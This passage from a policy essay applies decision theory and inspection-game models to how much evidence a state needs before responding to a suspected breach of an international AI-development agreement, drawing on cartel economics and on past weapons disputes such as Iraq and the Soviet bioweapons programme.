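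Resuming development has a low threshold in the running example because the suspension is temporary. Gan's payoffs describe a permanent return to racing, which has a much higher threshold. When a rival breaks out, a country gets 0.6 units if it keeps waiting and 1.0 if it restarts, so B is 0.4. When both countries comply, each gets 2.5, and a mistaken restart would reduce that to 1.0, so C is 1.5. The threshold is 1.5/1.9, or 79 per cent, a calculation that is not part of Gan's model. The 18 per cent probability that followed a possibly false finding in the previous section is far too low to justify a permanent restart.

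Even certain proof of a violation may not justify resuming development. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. Resuming is worthwhile there because Gan assumes that a country values control over the future at 4 units and survival without it at 1. If it valued survival without control at more than 3 units, it would do better to let the rival win than to join the race, and B would be negative. A government that greatly fears losing control of AI might therefore refuse to resume development at any level of proof, yet still consider a strike.

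The state can limit the harm of a mistaken suspension by resuming training without ending inspections. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on agreements that use special hardware to verify what AI chips are doing, states would probably respond to a violation by refusing to comply or to allow verification themselves, leaving everyone in more danger. If both sides kept the inspections, each could still see how far the other had gone beyond the limit, and they would find it easier to restore.

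*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties for repeated ambiguous violations. For a government unsure of the evidence in a single case, a partial penalty makes sense only if reducing the penalty shrinks C by a larger proportion than B. If half a suspension has half the B and half the C, its threshold is still 14 per cent, and above that level the full suspension is worth twice as much. It is plausible that C shrinks more, because a complying rival is more likely to leave the agreement over a full suspension than over a small one.

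### Sabotage and military attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe attacks on a rival's AI project. It begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally broader hostilities. A covert attack might corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame an ordinary fault, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect little diplomatic fallout.

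The same secrecy limits what sabotage can achieve, since a violator that thinks a software bug caused the damage has no reason to stop cheating. MIRI adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good saved copy. Attacks on hardware may not damage enough machines. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. A delay can still be valuable if it gives inspectors time to finish, but B is much smaller than it would be if the attack ended the project.

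C depends heavily on whether the victim traces the attack. Suppose covert sabotage averts 2 units of harm, and that attacking a complying state does 0.2 units of harm if the state does not trace the attack and 20 if it does. With a 1 per cent chance of being traced, C is about 0.4 and the threshold is 17 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, C is about 2.2 and the threshold is 52 per cent. If a state attacks five times, with a 10 per cent chance of being traced each time, the chance that at least one attack is traced is 41 per cent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether a state could sabotage a rival repeatedly. Even when the chance of being traced is only 1 per cent, an inspection averts more harm than sabotage and does less, so the government should consider sabotage only if the rival keeps inspectors out.

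C also depends on what the attack targets. An attack that spoils only training runs does little damage to a commercial data centre that serves existing models, whereas cutting the electricity damages any site. The more an attack's damage depends on the forbidden activity taking place, the smaller its C.

A missile strike is fast and hard to defend against, but it destroys only what the attacker can find. A researcher at MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed agreement. If the rival has some of these unmonitored chips at another site, it could continue the training run there from a saved copy of the model. Seizing or disabling hardware, which MIRI includes among its later steps, would be easier to reverse than bombing it, because the owner could get intact chips back.

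C is large for a strike mainly because of the risk of retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Remote locations would reduce deaths, but the owner might still see the attack as an act of war.

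*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the risk of nuclear escalation a substantive downside of deterrence by sabotage, but argues that an AI race would increase that risk too, and can't determine which danger is greater. Officials who count only one of these dangers will set the wrong threshold, because a war that a mistaken strike might start is part of C, while a war that a race might start, and that the strike would prevent, is part of B.

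Leaders may also be unwilling to attack even a proven violator. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges this possibility but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably enforce the limit on others. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers a related case without a treaty, in which China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that China would then use attacks to delay American AI development by at least six months, and gives fear of retaliation as a reason it might not. Neither argument shows what leaders would do with ambiguous evidence. A leader who would bomb a proven violator could reasonably refuse to bomb a suspect who is as likely as not to be innocent.

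### When a severe response needs less evidence

More severe responses often need stronger evidence, because C usually grows faster than B as severity increases. But when milder responses stop working, a more severe one may not need stronger evidence.

A milder response can require more evidence than a severe one if it acts too slowly. Suppose the rival will finish its secret run in a few weeks. Suspending the agreement would then leave the monitoring state too little time to catch up, so the B of suspension might fall from 6 to 0.3 while its C stayed at 1. Its threshold would rise to 77 per cent. If a strike could still stop the run and kept its B of 9, its threshold would remain 69 per cent. At a probability of 72 per cent, the state would have a case for striking the site but not for suspending the agreement.

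Mild steps can also warn the violator. Scher and colleagues would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors after the inspectors demand access, and would let officials watch the site and search departing people and vehicles in the meantime. That would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but the violator could still send out a half-trained model over a network cable. If a query or an inspection gave the violator time to copy the model to another site, a later strike would avert less harm. If the strike's B fell below 6, suspension would be better at every probability. A government that expects this has some reason to skip the milder step, but only if its evidence already justifies the more severe response.

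Trying each response in turn can use up the time available. Suppose a government has ten weeks to stop a violation, and a query takes one week, an inspection takes three and sanctions need eight to have any effect. If it waited for each step to fail before starting the next, the sanctions would take effect two weeks too late. It could save time by starting some steps together, or by leaving out sanctions that would work too late. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort that normally follows milder measures, but they make an exception for emergencies and time-sensitive situations. Even then, their draft requires credible evidence.

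Even if suspension and inspection both became useless, the strike's switching point would fall only from 86 to 69 per cent, and the likelihood ratio required from 120 to 42. The switching point could fall no further unless the strike's own B or C changed, so the satellite evidence would still be much too weak.

### Harassment and escalation

A low threshold for mild responses, such as inspections, can lead to too many of them. A rival could use frequent inspections to spy on its competitor or disrupt its work, and even honest monitors might request more than they need. The 200 monitored sites produced about 24 false alarms a year. If each led to an inspection, the total harm would be 2.4 units, more than twice that of a wrongful suspension. A threshold based on the harm of a single inspection doesn't account for this total.

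Part of the remedy is to limit the number of inspections. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, fewer than those false alarms would require, so monitors would have to settle most alarms with queries and save inspections for the cases that remained suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an advantage of making investigations expensive for the inspected state, which would then have a reason to cooperate carefully and avoid triggering them. But this works only if careful behaviour prevents investigations. If most alarms come from faulty sensors, a complying state would pay for investigations it couldn't prevent.

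Each mild step may make the next one easier to take. Officials who have publicly demanded an inspection may feel unable to back down when it finds little. Responses can also create apparent evidence of guilt. If the monitoring state wrongly suspends the agreement, the other side may resume training, and analysts may mistake this new activity for confirmation that it had been cheating. To avoid this, analysts have to judge the original suspicion on evidence from before the suspension, or on evidence that the suspension could not have produced.

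Supporters of gradual escalation reply that it gives both sides chances to stop. MIRI observes that it lets a violator back down before the worst attacks, and lets the other side learn whether the earlier attacks were enough. Delaney thinks that a state escalating gradually would show its real limits and leave time to negotiate before a full-scale war.

In the running example, an early inspection would be more likely to ease the conflict than to escalate it. Suppose inspectors visit the undeclared building when the probability of a violation is 32 per cent, with the same error rates as the one-month test in the previous section. About seven times in ten they would find nothing, and the probability would drop to 9 per cent, too low to justify suspension. A government that refused to inspect until it had stronger evidence would miss the chance to clear an innocent state.

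In the other three cases, the inspectors would report a violation and the probability would rise to 88 per cent, just above the switching point for a strike. Two pieces of evidence would have raised the probability from 5 per cent to a level that appears to justify war. But the strike would be worth only about 0.4 units more than suspension, and would lose that advantage if the strike's C were 24 instead of 20. No government could estimate the harm of attacking a nuclear power that precisely. Since there is still a 12 per cent chance that the building does not violate the agreement, the government should suspend the agreement and keep looking for evidence.

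## How a rival responds to a known threshold

The calculations so far have treated the probability of cheating as fixed, like the prevalence of a disease, which doesn't rise because a hospital raises its cutoff for treatment. But a government that learns how much evidence its rival requires may decide to cheat after all, cheat on a smaller scale, or use a method that leaves fewer traces. The threshold therefore affects the prior probability of cheating that the monitoring state relies on when applying it, and a threshold that looks right for a single case may encourage the next violation.

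### An inspection game with false alarms

Game theorists took up this problem in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) describes a simple version with an inspector and an inspected state. The state gets zero if it complies and nobody accuses it. It gains G if it cheats undetected, loses a penalty P if the inspector catches it cheating, and loses a smaller amount F if it complies but the inspector raises a false alarm.

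On average, cheating is worth beta × G − (1 − beta) × P to the inspected state, and complying is worth −alpha × F. Compliance therefore pays when

beta < (P − alpha × F) / (P + G).

Without false alarms, the limit on beta would be P / (P + G), the form of Gan's deterrence condition. False alarms lower the limit because a rival can then be punished even when it complies, and a rival that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to comply. If monitors flag honest and dishonest sites equally often and both receive the full punishment, the rival always gains by cheating.

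Suppose the penalty is 4, the gain from undetected cheating is 8, and a false alarm costs the complier 1. Compliance then pays when beta is below (4 − alpha)/12. Suppose too that the monitors' evidence is a normally distributed score with a d-prime of 2, in the terms of signal detection theory. (The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Value of cheating | Value of complying |
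|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 3.5 | −0.01 |
| 3% | 45% | 1.4 | −0.03 |
| 6% | 33% | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 10% | 24% | −1.2 | −0.10 |
| 20% | 12% | −2.5 | −0.20 |

Deterrence begins at a false alarm rate of about 6 per cent, where the miss rate is about 33 per cent. A monitor that insisted on a 1 per cent false alarm rate would almost never accuse an innocent state, but its rival would have a good reason to cheat. Accepting a rate above 6 per cent makes cheating even less attractive, but a rational rival would already comply at 6 per cent, so the extra false alarms mostly add harm.

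The 6 per cent false alarm rate depends heavily on the quality of the evidence and the stakes. Deterrence would need a rate of about 31 per cent with a d-prime of 1, but only 0.5 per cent with a d-prime of 3. If an undetected violation were worth 16 to the rival instead of 8, the monitors would have to accept a rate of 13 per cent.

The monitors also need to know the d-prime for the method of cheating the rival would choose. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes earlier work by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the inspector fixes a false alarm rate, assumes that the violator will use whichever method is hardest to detect at that rate, and picks the test that does best against it. Engineers who measured a d-prime of 3 against a carelessly hidden training run would set the false alarm rate at 0.5 per cent. If a careful cheat could reduce the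 d-prime to 1, they would miss 94 per cent of its violations.

### What happens if the state decides case by case

Suppose the monitoring state makes no promises and decides each time whether to run the check and act on the result. Avenhaus shows that steady compliance then can't be an equilibrium. If the rival were sure to comply, checking would produce only false alarms. The monitoring state would stop checking and the rival would start to cheat, so both sides end up acting unpredictably.

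With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent and the same costs to the monitoring state as for suspending the agreement (B of 6 and C of 1), the state would check about 88 per cent of the time and the rival would cheat about 2.1 per cent of the time. An alarm would then raise the probability of a violation to 14 per cent, which is exactly the threshold for suspension. If the rival cheated more often, the state would always act on alarms and the rival would no longer gain from cheating. If it cheated less often, the state would have no reason to check. The prior therefore depends on the monitoring state's own costs, and analysts cannot estimate it from the rival's character alone.

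In this version of the game, a harsher penalty leads the state to check less often but does not reduce cheating. Doubling the penalty from 4 to 8 reduces the share of occasions on which the state checks from 88 to 66 per cent, while the rival still cheats 2.1 per cent of the time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report the same result from George Tsebelis's work on crime, in which heavier sentences change how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. The result assumes that the police, or the monitoring state, will relax enforcement as soon as they can.

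Officials have often complained that such models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts can only show that a state will prefer not to cheat by working out what would happen if it did.

### Announcing the false alarm rate

Avenhaus then changes the rules so that the inspector always checks, chooses the false alarm rate and announces it credibly. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate that makes complying better for the inspected state than violating, about 6 per cent in the example, and the state then complies.

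At exactly that rate, the rival is indifferent between cheating and complying. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) explains that it can still be expected to comply, because otherwise the inspector could announce a very slightly tougher policy and make compliance strictly better. In von Stengel's model, the inspector does better by announcing the policy than by deciding case by case, and the inspected party does no worse. A real government would want a wider margin, since it can only guess what a breakout is worth to its rival. If it announced 6 per cent and the rival valued an undetected violation at 16 units, cheating would be worth about 2.6 units to the rival.

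For monitoring that continues indefinitely, *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) replaces the two error rates with the average time until an alarm at a complying site and the average time until an alarm at a cheating site. Statisticians already use these averages to design tests such as CUSUM, so a government could announce its policy in the same terms.

Von Stengel also considers an inspector with a fixed number of inspections, which the other side can count. The inspector commits to using a verifiable random device, a "roulette wheel", to determine in each period whether to inspect. The inspected state then complies while any inspections remain and cheats once they run out. Suppose an agreement allowed two inspections over four quarters, each certain to catch a violation in progress, and the penalty were half the gain, as in the example. Under the best random schedule, the inspections would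 have a 36 per cent chance of running out with time left, and a violation would follow. A third inspection would reduce that chance to 12 per cent. A yearly cap on challenge inspections, such as the 20 that Scher and colleagues propose, has the same drawback, since monitors who use up their allowance by October cannot make another challenge inspection that year.

### When every alarm is false

If announcing the threshold deters the rival from ever cheating, every alarm the monitors raise is false. A monitoring state that knows this should do nothing when an alarm comes, by its own threshold, because its prior probability of a violation is zero and no evidence can raise it. Doing nothing also spares the state the harm of a wrongful response. But a rival that expects the state to reason this way will cheat, because it has no reason to fear an alarm.

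In practice the prior probability of cheating is never zero, since leaders miscalculate and governments change. At the 6 per cent rate, an alarm is about 11 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is complying. Suspending the agreement after an alarm is then in the monitoring state's interest if the prior is above about 1.5 per cent. For a missile strike, the prior would have to be above 17 per cent. A threat to suspend the agreement after such an alarm can therefore be believable even when deterrence mostly works, but a threat to strike would have to rely on a commitment that the government would badly want to break.

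More investigation can weaken deterrence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a state that suspects a cyberattack and may retaliate against any of several possible attackers. They find that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but that seeking too much certainty about who is guilty can weaken it. They also show that better information can leave the state worse off if it can't commit to a response, even when there is only one suspect.

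The inspection example shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior is 2 per cent. An alarm raises the probability of a violation to 19 per cent, above the 14 per cent threshold, so the monitoring state suspends the agreement and a violator faces a 67 per cent chance of punishment. Now suppose the state gains a follow-up test that proves half of the real violations behind its alarms and never wrongly accuses anyone. If the test fails to confirm an alarm, the probability of a violation is 10 per cent, below the threshold, so the state does not act. It no longer punishes innocent states, but a violator's chance of punishment has fallen to 34 per cent. Cheating is now worth about 4 units, so the state's decisions encourage further violations even though each is correct by its own threshold.

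A state that could commit itself would promise to respond to some unconfirmed alarms as well. In Baliga and colleagues' model, it should retaliate more than an uncommitted state would after some kinds of evidence, but possibly less after the most ambiguous kinds. For an AI agreement, that would argue for a firm promise to respond to strong alarms and for restraint after weak ones that point almost equally to several explanations.

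### Price wars without cheating

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed period, then resume the cartel.

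In the model's equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so they infer from a low price only that demand was weak. They still start a price war, which punishes firms that haven't cheated. Green and Porter explain that if the firms ignored low prices, each would gain by secretly producing more, and the cartel would collapse.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices and a 2.5 per cent chance each week that weak demand triggers a ten-week price war. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them, although no member has broken the agreement. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. The repeated price wars held the cartel together, though an outsider might have seen them as a sign that it kept failing. The same could be true of an AI agreement that both sides suspended from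 time to time.

The length of a punishment matters a great deal when some punishments are mistaken. If both parties are honest and monitors check once a quarter with a false alarm rate of 6 per cent, an agreement that ends for good at the first alarm has an 8 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If each alarm instead suspends the agreement for one quarter, it is in force about 94 per cent of the time.

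But a short suspension is a smaller penalty, so it deters less unless the monitors raise the alarm more readily. The table shows this trade-off for a d-prime of 2 and a gain of 8, assuming that the complier always loses a quarter of the penalty in a false alarm.

| Penalty | False alarm rate needed to deter | Miss rate | Complier's average loss per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.05 |
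| 4 | 6.0% | 33% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 13% | 19% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 0.06 |

The complier's average loss hardly changes, because punishments are milder but more frequent. But the miss rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent. A government that fears a rival's breakout more than it fears friction should prefer frequent, mild punishments, because they give it a much better chance of catching a violation if deterrence fails. Mild punishments are also less likely to provoke a complier into leaving. However, few parliaments would put up with an agreement that accused an honest country every year.

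A state can also wait to act until evidence has built up over many rounds. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who keep testing whether the other side's record fits what it promised, and who switch permanently to punishment once it no longer does. The paper compares this method to anti-doping rules, under which officials track an athlete's blood values for years and act when the athlete is sufficiently unlikely to be clean.

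They offer two versions. The first caps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, however long the game lasts, but it protects only against a violator who cheats in the same way in every round. The second tests the record in separate blocks of rounds and can deter any pattern of cheating, including a long spell of good behaviour followed by a burst of violations. However, it has no lifetime cap on false punishment. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate per block, for example, an honest player would have a 33 per cent chance of being falsely punished within 40 blocks. For an AI agreement the second version looks safer, because a rival has a strong incentive to build up a good record before it tries to break out.

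Both models assume that the players will interact indefinitely and care about the future. Cartel members can punish a firm next week for what it did this week. A state that has gained a decisive lead may be beyond punishment, so the response has to hurt it, or be certain to follow, before the breakout is complete. Green and Porter's firms also cannot single out a suspect. States can demand to inspect a particular building, which lets them avoid some of the retaliation that would correspond to the firms' price wars.

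### Violations that fit under the threshold

The examples so far have assumed violations of one size, but a rival that knows the cutoff can choose a smaller one. Suppose a violation half as large brings half the gain (4) and is half as easy to distinguish from compliance (a d-prime of 1). At the 6 per cent false alarm rate, the monitors would miss 71 per cent of such violations, and each would be worth about 1.7 units to the rival even with the penalty still at 4. The announced rate therefore deters the large violation but not the one half its size. To deter violations of every size, the monitors would need a false alarm rate of about 20 per cent.

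An agreement's definitions create a second threshold that a rival can stay under. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for dangerous development, because experts can't yet agree on how to judge directly whether a system is safe. A run just short of the limit is legal, however capable the model. Monitors who see many runs at 95 per cent of the limit should suspect that some are larger than declared, but the country may simply be taking care to stay within the limit.

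Cumulative tests, like those used in plutonium accounting, can detect a series of small violations that each fall below the threshold. A government can also tolerate violations too small to produce a decisive lead, so that it needs to deter only the large ones. Because queries require less evidence than penalties, a rival that stays below the threshold for penalties can still be queried.

Collecting more data can also help. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) model a defender looking for signs of an attack and an attacker who chooses how its data will look, where some disguises burden the attacker more than others. They find that the defender's errors still shrink exponentially as observations accumulate. Under their assumptions, the errors shrink as fast as if the attacker had used its least burdensome disguise. But the result requires that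 no available disguise looks exactly like innocent behaviour. Monitoring with a power meter would fail this condition if a secret training run could draw power exactly as a commercial service does.

### Published and secret thresholds

The main argument for publishing the threshold is that a threat can deter only a rival that knows about it. Publishing it also lets a complying state stay well below the threshold and check afterwards whether its accuser followed the rule. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, Baliga and his co-authors argue that governments need to state a deterrence doctrine and commit to it if others are to believe their threats.

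Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a rival to cheat by exactly the permitted amount. It also keeps third parties who want the agreement to fail from learning how much false evidence they would need to plant. Attackers already leave false trails in cyber conflict. Baliga and colleagues recall that, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In their model, attackers prefer to imitate states that already have a bad reputation.

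But a secret threshold can fail without anyone noticing. The rival may think the threshold is more lenient than it is, cheat, and set off a crisis that a published one would have prevented. The monitoring state can also change a secret threshold whenever its politics change, so a complying state can't tell whether it was accused because of the evidence or because a new minister lowered the threshold.

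A state could get most of both advantages by publishing the probabilities and keeping the outcomes secret, as with von Stengel's roulette wheel. Suppose chip counts were exact and an agreement penalised any gap above 20,000 chips. A rival could divert 19,999 a year at no risk. If instead a random device picked a new cutoff each year between 0 and 40,000, and both sides knew this, the same diversion would carry a 50 per cent chance of the penalty. Real chip counts contain errors, so the range would have to start above the gaps that honest bookkeeping produces. The same method works for choosing inspection sites and dates. A rival needs to know how likely an inspection is, and inspectors lose nothing by disclosing this as long as they keep the sites and dates secret.

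Some governments prefer to be vague about the response itself and warn only of serious consequences. Vagueness discourages a rival from going right up to a line, and it lets the government drop a doubtful case without breaking its word. But the rival knows this too, and may conclude that the government will drop every case. A government can therefore defend being vague about which alarms it will respond to more easily than being vague about whether it will respond at all.

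A state that can't bind itself may have to incur a cost to prove its resolve. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes how a defender with a lot at stake can send a signal so costly that a defender with little at stake wouldn't copy it. Under an AI agreement, the monitoring state might keep its own training programme ready to restart at short notice. That costs money every month, and a government that never meant to respond would have little reason to pay for it.

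### How a complying state can clear itself

A complying state wants to end a false alarm quickly, while a violator usually wants delay, so monitors can learn from how a state responds to a proposed inspection. Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 1 per cent and an alarm has raised it to 10 per cent. The monitoring state proposes an inspection, which nine out of ten complying states would accept but only two out of ten violators would. Acceptance lowers the probability to about 2.5 per cent before the inspectors have looked at anything, and refusal raises it to about 48 per cent.

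The monitoring state learns much less from the offer if cheats have time to move the work elsewhere, or if many honest states refuse it to protect their secrets. An agreement can reduce both problems by shortening the notice period and limiting what inspectors may see. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons, along with secure receipts for the use of computing power. A compliant state that routinely kept such receipts could answer many accusations without opening the building to inspectors. It would have to start keeping them before any alarm, because records that appear only after an accusation are easy to doubt.

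Besides showing that it has obeyed the rules, a state may want to show what it would do with an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage from AI and a rival that might attack first to prevent this. The leading state tries to signal that it would not use the advantage against its rival's sovereignty. The rival would learn nothing from a promise that an aggressive state could make just as easily. Opening a site to inspectors is more convincing because a violator has much more to lose from it than a complier.

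Quick clearance also strengthens deterrence, since it reduces the harm a false alarm does to a complier without reducing the penalty for a violator. The gain is small when the evidence is good. At a d-prime of 2, reducing F from 4, where the complier suffers the full penalty, to 1 lowers the required false alarm rate from 6.6 to 6.0 per cent. At a d-prime of 1, the same reduction lowers the rate from 47 to 31 per cent. Letting accused states clear themselves therefore helps most when an agreement has to rely on weak instruments.

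### When inspectors can ignore false alarms

If clearing an alarm is quick and cheap, inspectors may be able to plan their visits as though false alarms didn't exist. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) conclude this about nuclear facilities in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*. In their model, an inspector makes two surprise visits during a year and takes a full inventory at the end. The operator wants any violation to go undetected for as long as possible, and the inspector times the visits to keep that period short.

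False alarms affect the best dates only through the quantity alpha × F / G, where G is now the operator's gain from a full year of undetected cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger expect this quantity to be very small and conclude that false alarms "may be ignored" in planning. With the numbers from the earlier example, it is 0.06 × 1/8, or 0.0075. The best dates for the two visits would be about day 105 and day 209 if the inspector ignored false alarms. Accounting for them moves the visits to about day 102 and day 206, a difference too small to matter in practice.

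But in Avenhaus and Krieger's numerical example, the quantity is 0.1 and the miss rate is 50 per cent. Under their formulas, false alarms then move the first visit from day 91 to day 59 and the second from day 183 to day 137. So the conclusion holds only where false alarms are rare or do the operator little harm compared with what it could gain by cheating.

The inspection model also depends on conditions that an AI agreement may not meet. In the model, the year-end inventory detects any violation with certainty, but an inventory of declared chips would not reveal a site that the monitors had never found. The operator's gain in the model grows steadily with time, so late detection is worse than early detection but always has some value. A training run, however, may be worth little until it finishes and a great deal afterwards. Finally, the model's inspector clears up any false alarm and the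 game continues, which is reasonable if an alarm leads to a second measurement or a visit, but not if it ends the agreement.

Monitors could therefore ignore the possibility of false alarms when they schedule routine visits to declared data centres, provided that each alarm leads only to further checks and not straight to a severe response. In the example, once the complier's loss from a false alarm exceeds about five times what it could gain by cheating, the formula puts the first visit at the very start of the year, before there is anything to inspect.

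## What evidence states required in past weapons disputes

Governments have rarely, if ever, calculated an evidence threshold before deciding whether a rival was hiding weapons. But inquiries, declassified assessments and inspectors' reports allow outsiders to reconstruct parts of some decisions, including how likely officials initially thought a violation was and how good their later evidence was. The table compares four well-documented disputes.

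| | Iraq, 2002–03 | Soviet biological weapons, 1979–92 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | Very high, after past use and deception | Moderate, under a treaty nobody could verify | Growing suspicion since 2001 | High for the ability to build a weapon, disputed for the intention |
| **Evidence** | Weak, partly from a fabricator | Strong for an accident, weaker for a weapons programme until 1989 | Nearly conclusive for a reactor, thin for a weapons programme | A measured uranium stockpile, disputed signs of weapons work |
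| **Time thought to remain** | Months to years | Days to weeks from an order to mass production | Weeks to months until the reactor started | About a week for the uranium, longer for a weapon |
| **Responses considered** | More inspections, invasion | Private protests, expert talks, public accusation | Diplomacy backed by threats, air strike | Negotiation, sanctions, air strikes |
| **What proved true** | No stockpiles, no active nuclear programme | A huge illegal programme | Very probably a reactor, purpose never proved | Not established |

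Four famous cases can't show how often states raise false alarms or miss violations. A government that quietly checks a suspicion and drops it leaves little public record, so the published history overrepresents crises. The cases are more useful for showing which estimates officials got wrong and how the downsides of acting affected their decisions.

### Iraq: a strong prior and weak evidence

The American and British governments had good reasons to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein's forces had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear programme. Iraq then obstructed the inspectors for years. The WMD Commission (2005), a US presidential commission, recounted that defenders of the intelligence agencies asked how anyone could have looked at that history and concluded that Saddam had no such weapons.

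Iraq's history justified strong suspicion, but US intelligence agencies reported something closer to certainty. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year if it bought the fissile material abroad, but otherwise probably not before 2007. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

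The new evidence behind these judgments was poor. Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him, so one false account could look like many. Iraq had also tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium and Energy Department experts believed were for artillery rockets. A state with rockets and no nuclear programme would have wanted such tubes too, so the attempted purchase was weak evidence of a nuclear programme.

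The WMD Commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor intelligence collection, mistakes in analysis and a failure to tell policymakers how much of the case rested on assumptions. It also found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq had no such weapons, and that they tended to dismiss this evidence when it arrived.

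A British inquiry under Lord Butler found similar faults. According to *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004), when ministers began considering military action in March 2002, the intelligence was "insufficiently robust" to justify claims that Iraq was breaching UN resolutions. That September, the government published a dossier that left out its intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence. Butler thought readers may have concluded that the intelligence was firmer than it was, RFE/RL (2004) reported.

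Meanwhile, UN inspectors were gathering better evidence. They returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By the end of February they had made more than 550 unannounced visits to about 350 sites, and Iraq had nearly always let them in promptly, according to a UN report published by Scoop. In January Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said he expected to be able to give credible assurance about nuclear weapons within a few months, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, according to a United Nations summary. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

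Those inspections should have reduced the confidence even of a government that was almost sure Iraq had an active weapons programme. Suppose, for illustration, that a government put the probability of such a programme at 90 per cent, and thought three months of inspections would have an 80 per cent chance of exposing it if it existed. A clean result would lower the probability to 64 per cent, and a second, independent clean round would lower it to 26 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably have suspected Iraq in March 2003 and still have had a lot to learn by waiting for more inspections.

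The drawback of waiting was that an invasion force had to stay in the Gulf through the summer. ElBaradei thought growing international pressure might explain why Iraq had begun to cooperate better, so sending the troops home might have ended the cooperation. But this also means that the alternative to war was continued inspections under military pressure. Choosing war over those inspections required stronger evidence than choosing it over doing nothing would have.

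After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The inquiries show that careful analysts would have reached a lower probability from the same material, which is better grounds for criticism than the outcome. The outcome alone doesn't prove that the threshold was too low, because a state that acts whenever it is 90 per cent sure will be wrong up to one time in ten.

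The governments also had motives beyond the weapons. Prime Minister Tony Blair accepted Butler's conclusions but refused to call the removal of Saddam Hussein a mistake, according to PBS NewsHour's *Britain's Iraq Intelligence Was Flawed, Inquiry Finds* (2004). A leader who values removing a dictator whether or not he has weapons will assign a larger B and a smaller C, and so will demand less evidence about the weapons. An outsider who infers an evidence threshold from the invasion can't tell how much this motive lowered it.

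### The Soviet biological weapons programme: a true accusation without proof

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and production of biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme just before signing the treaty. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production facilities, some of which could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. American officials recognised in 1972 that they couldn't reliably verify the treaty, according to a policy paper in CIA files.

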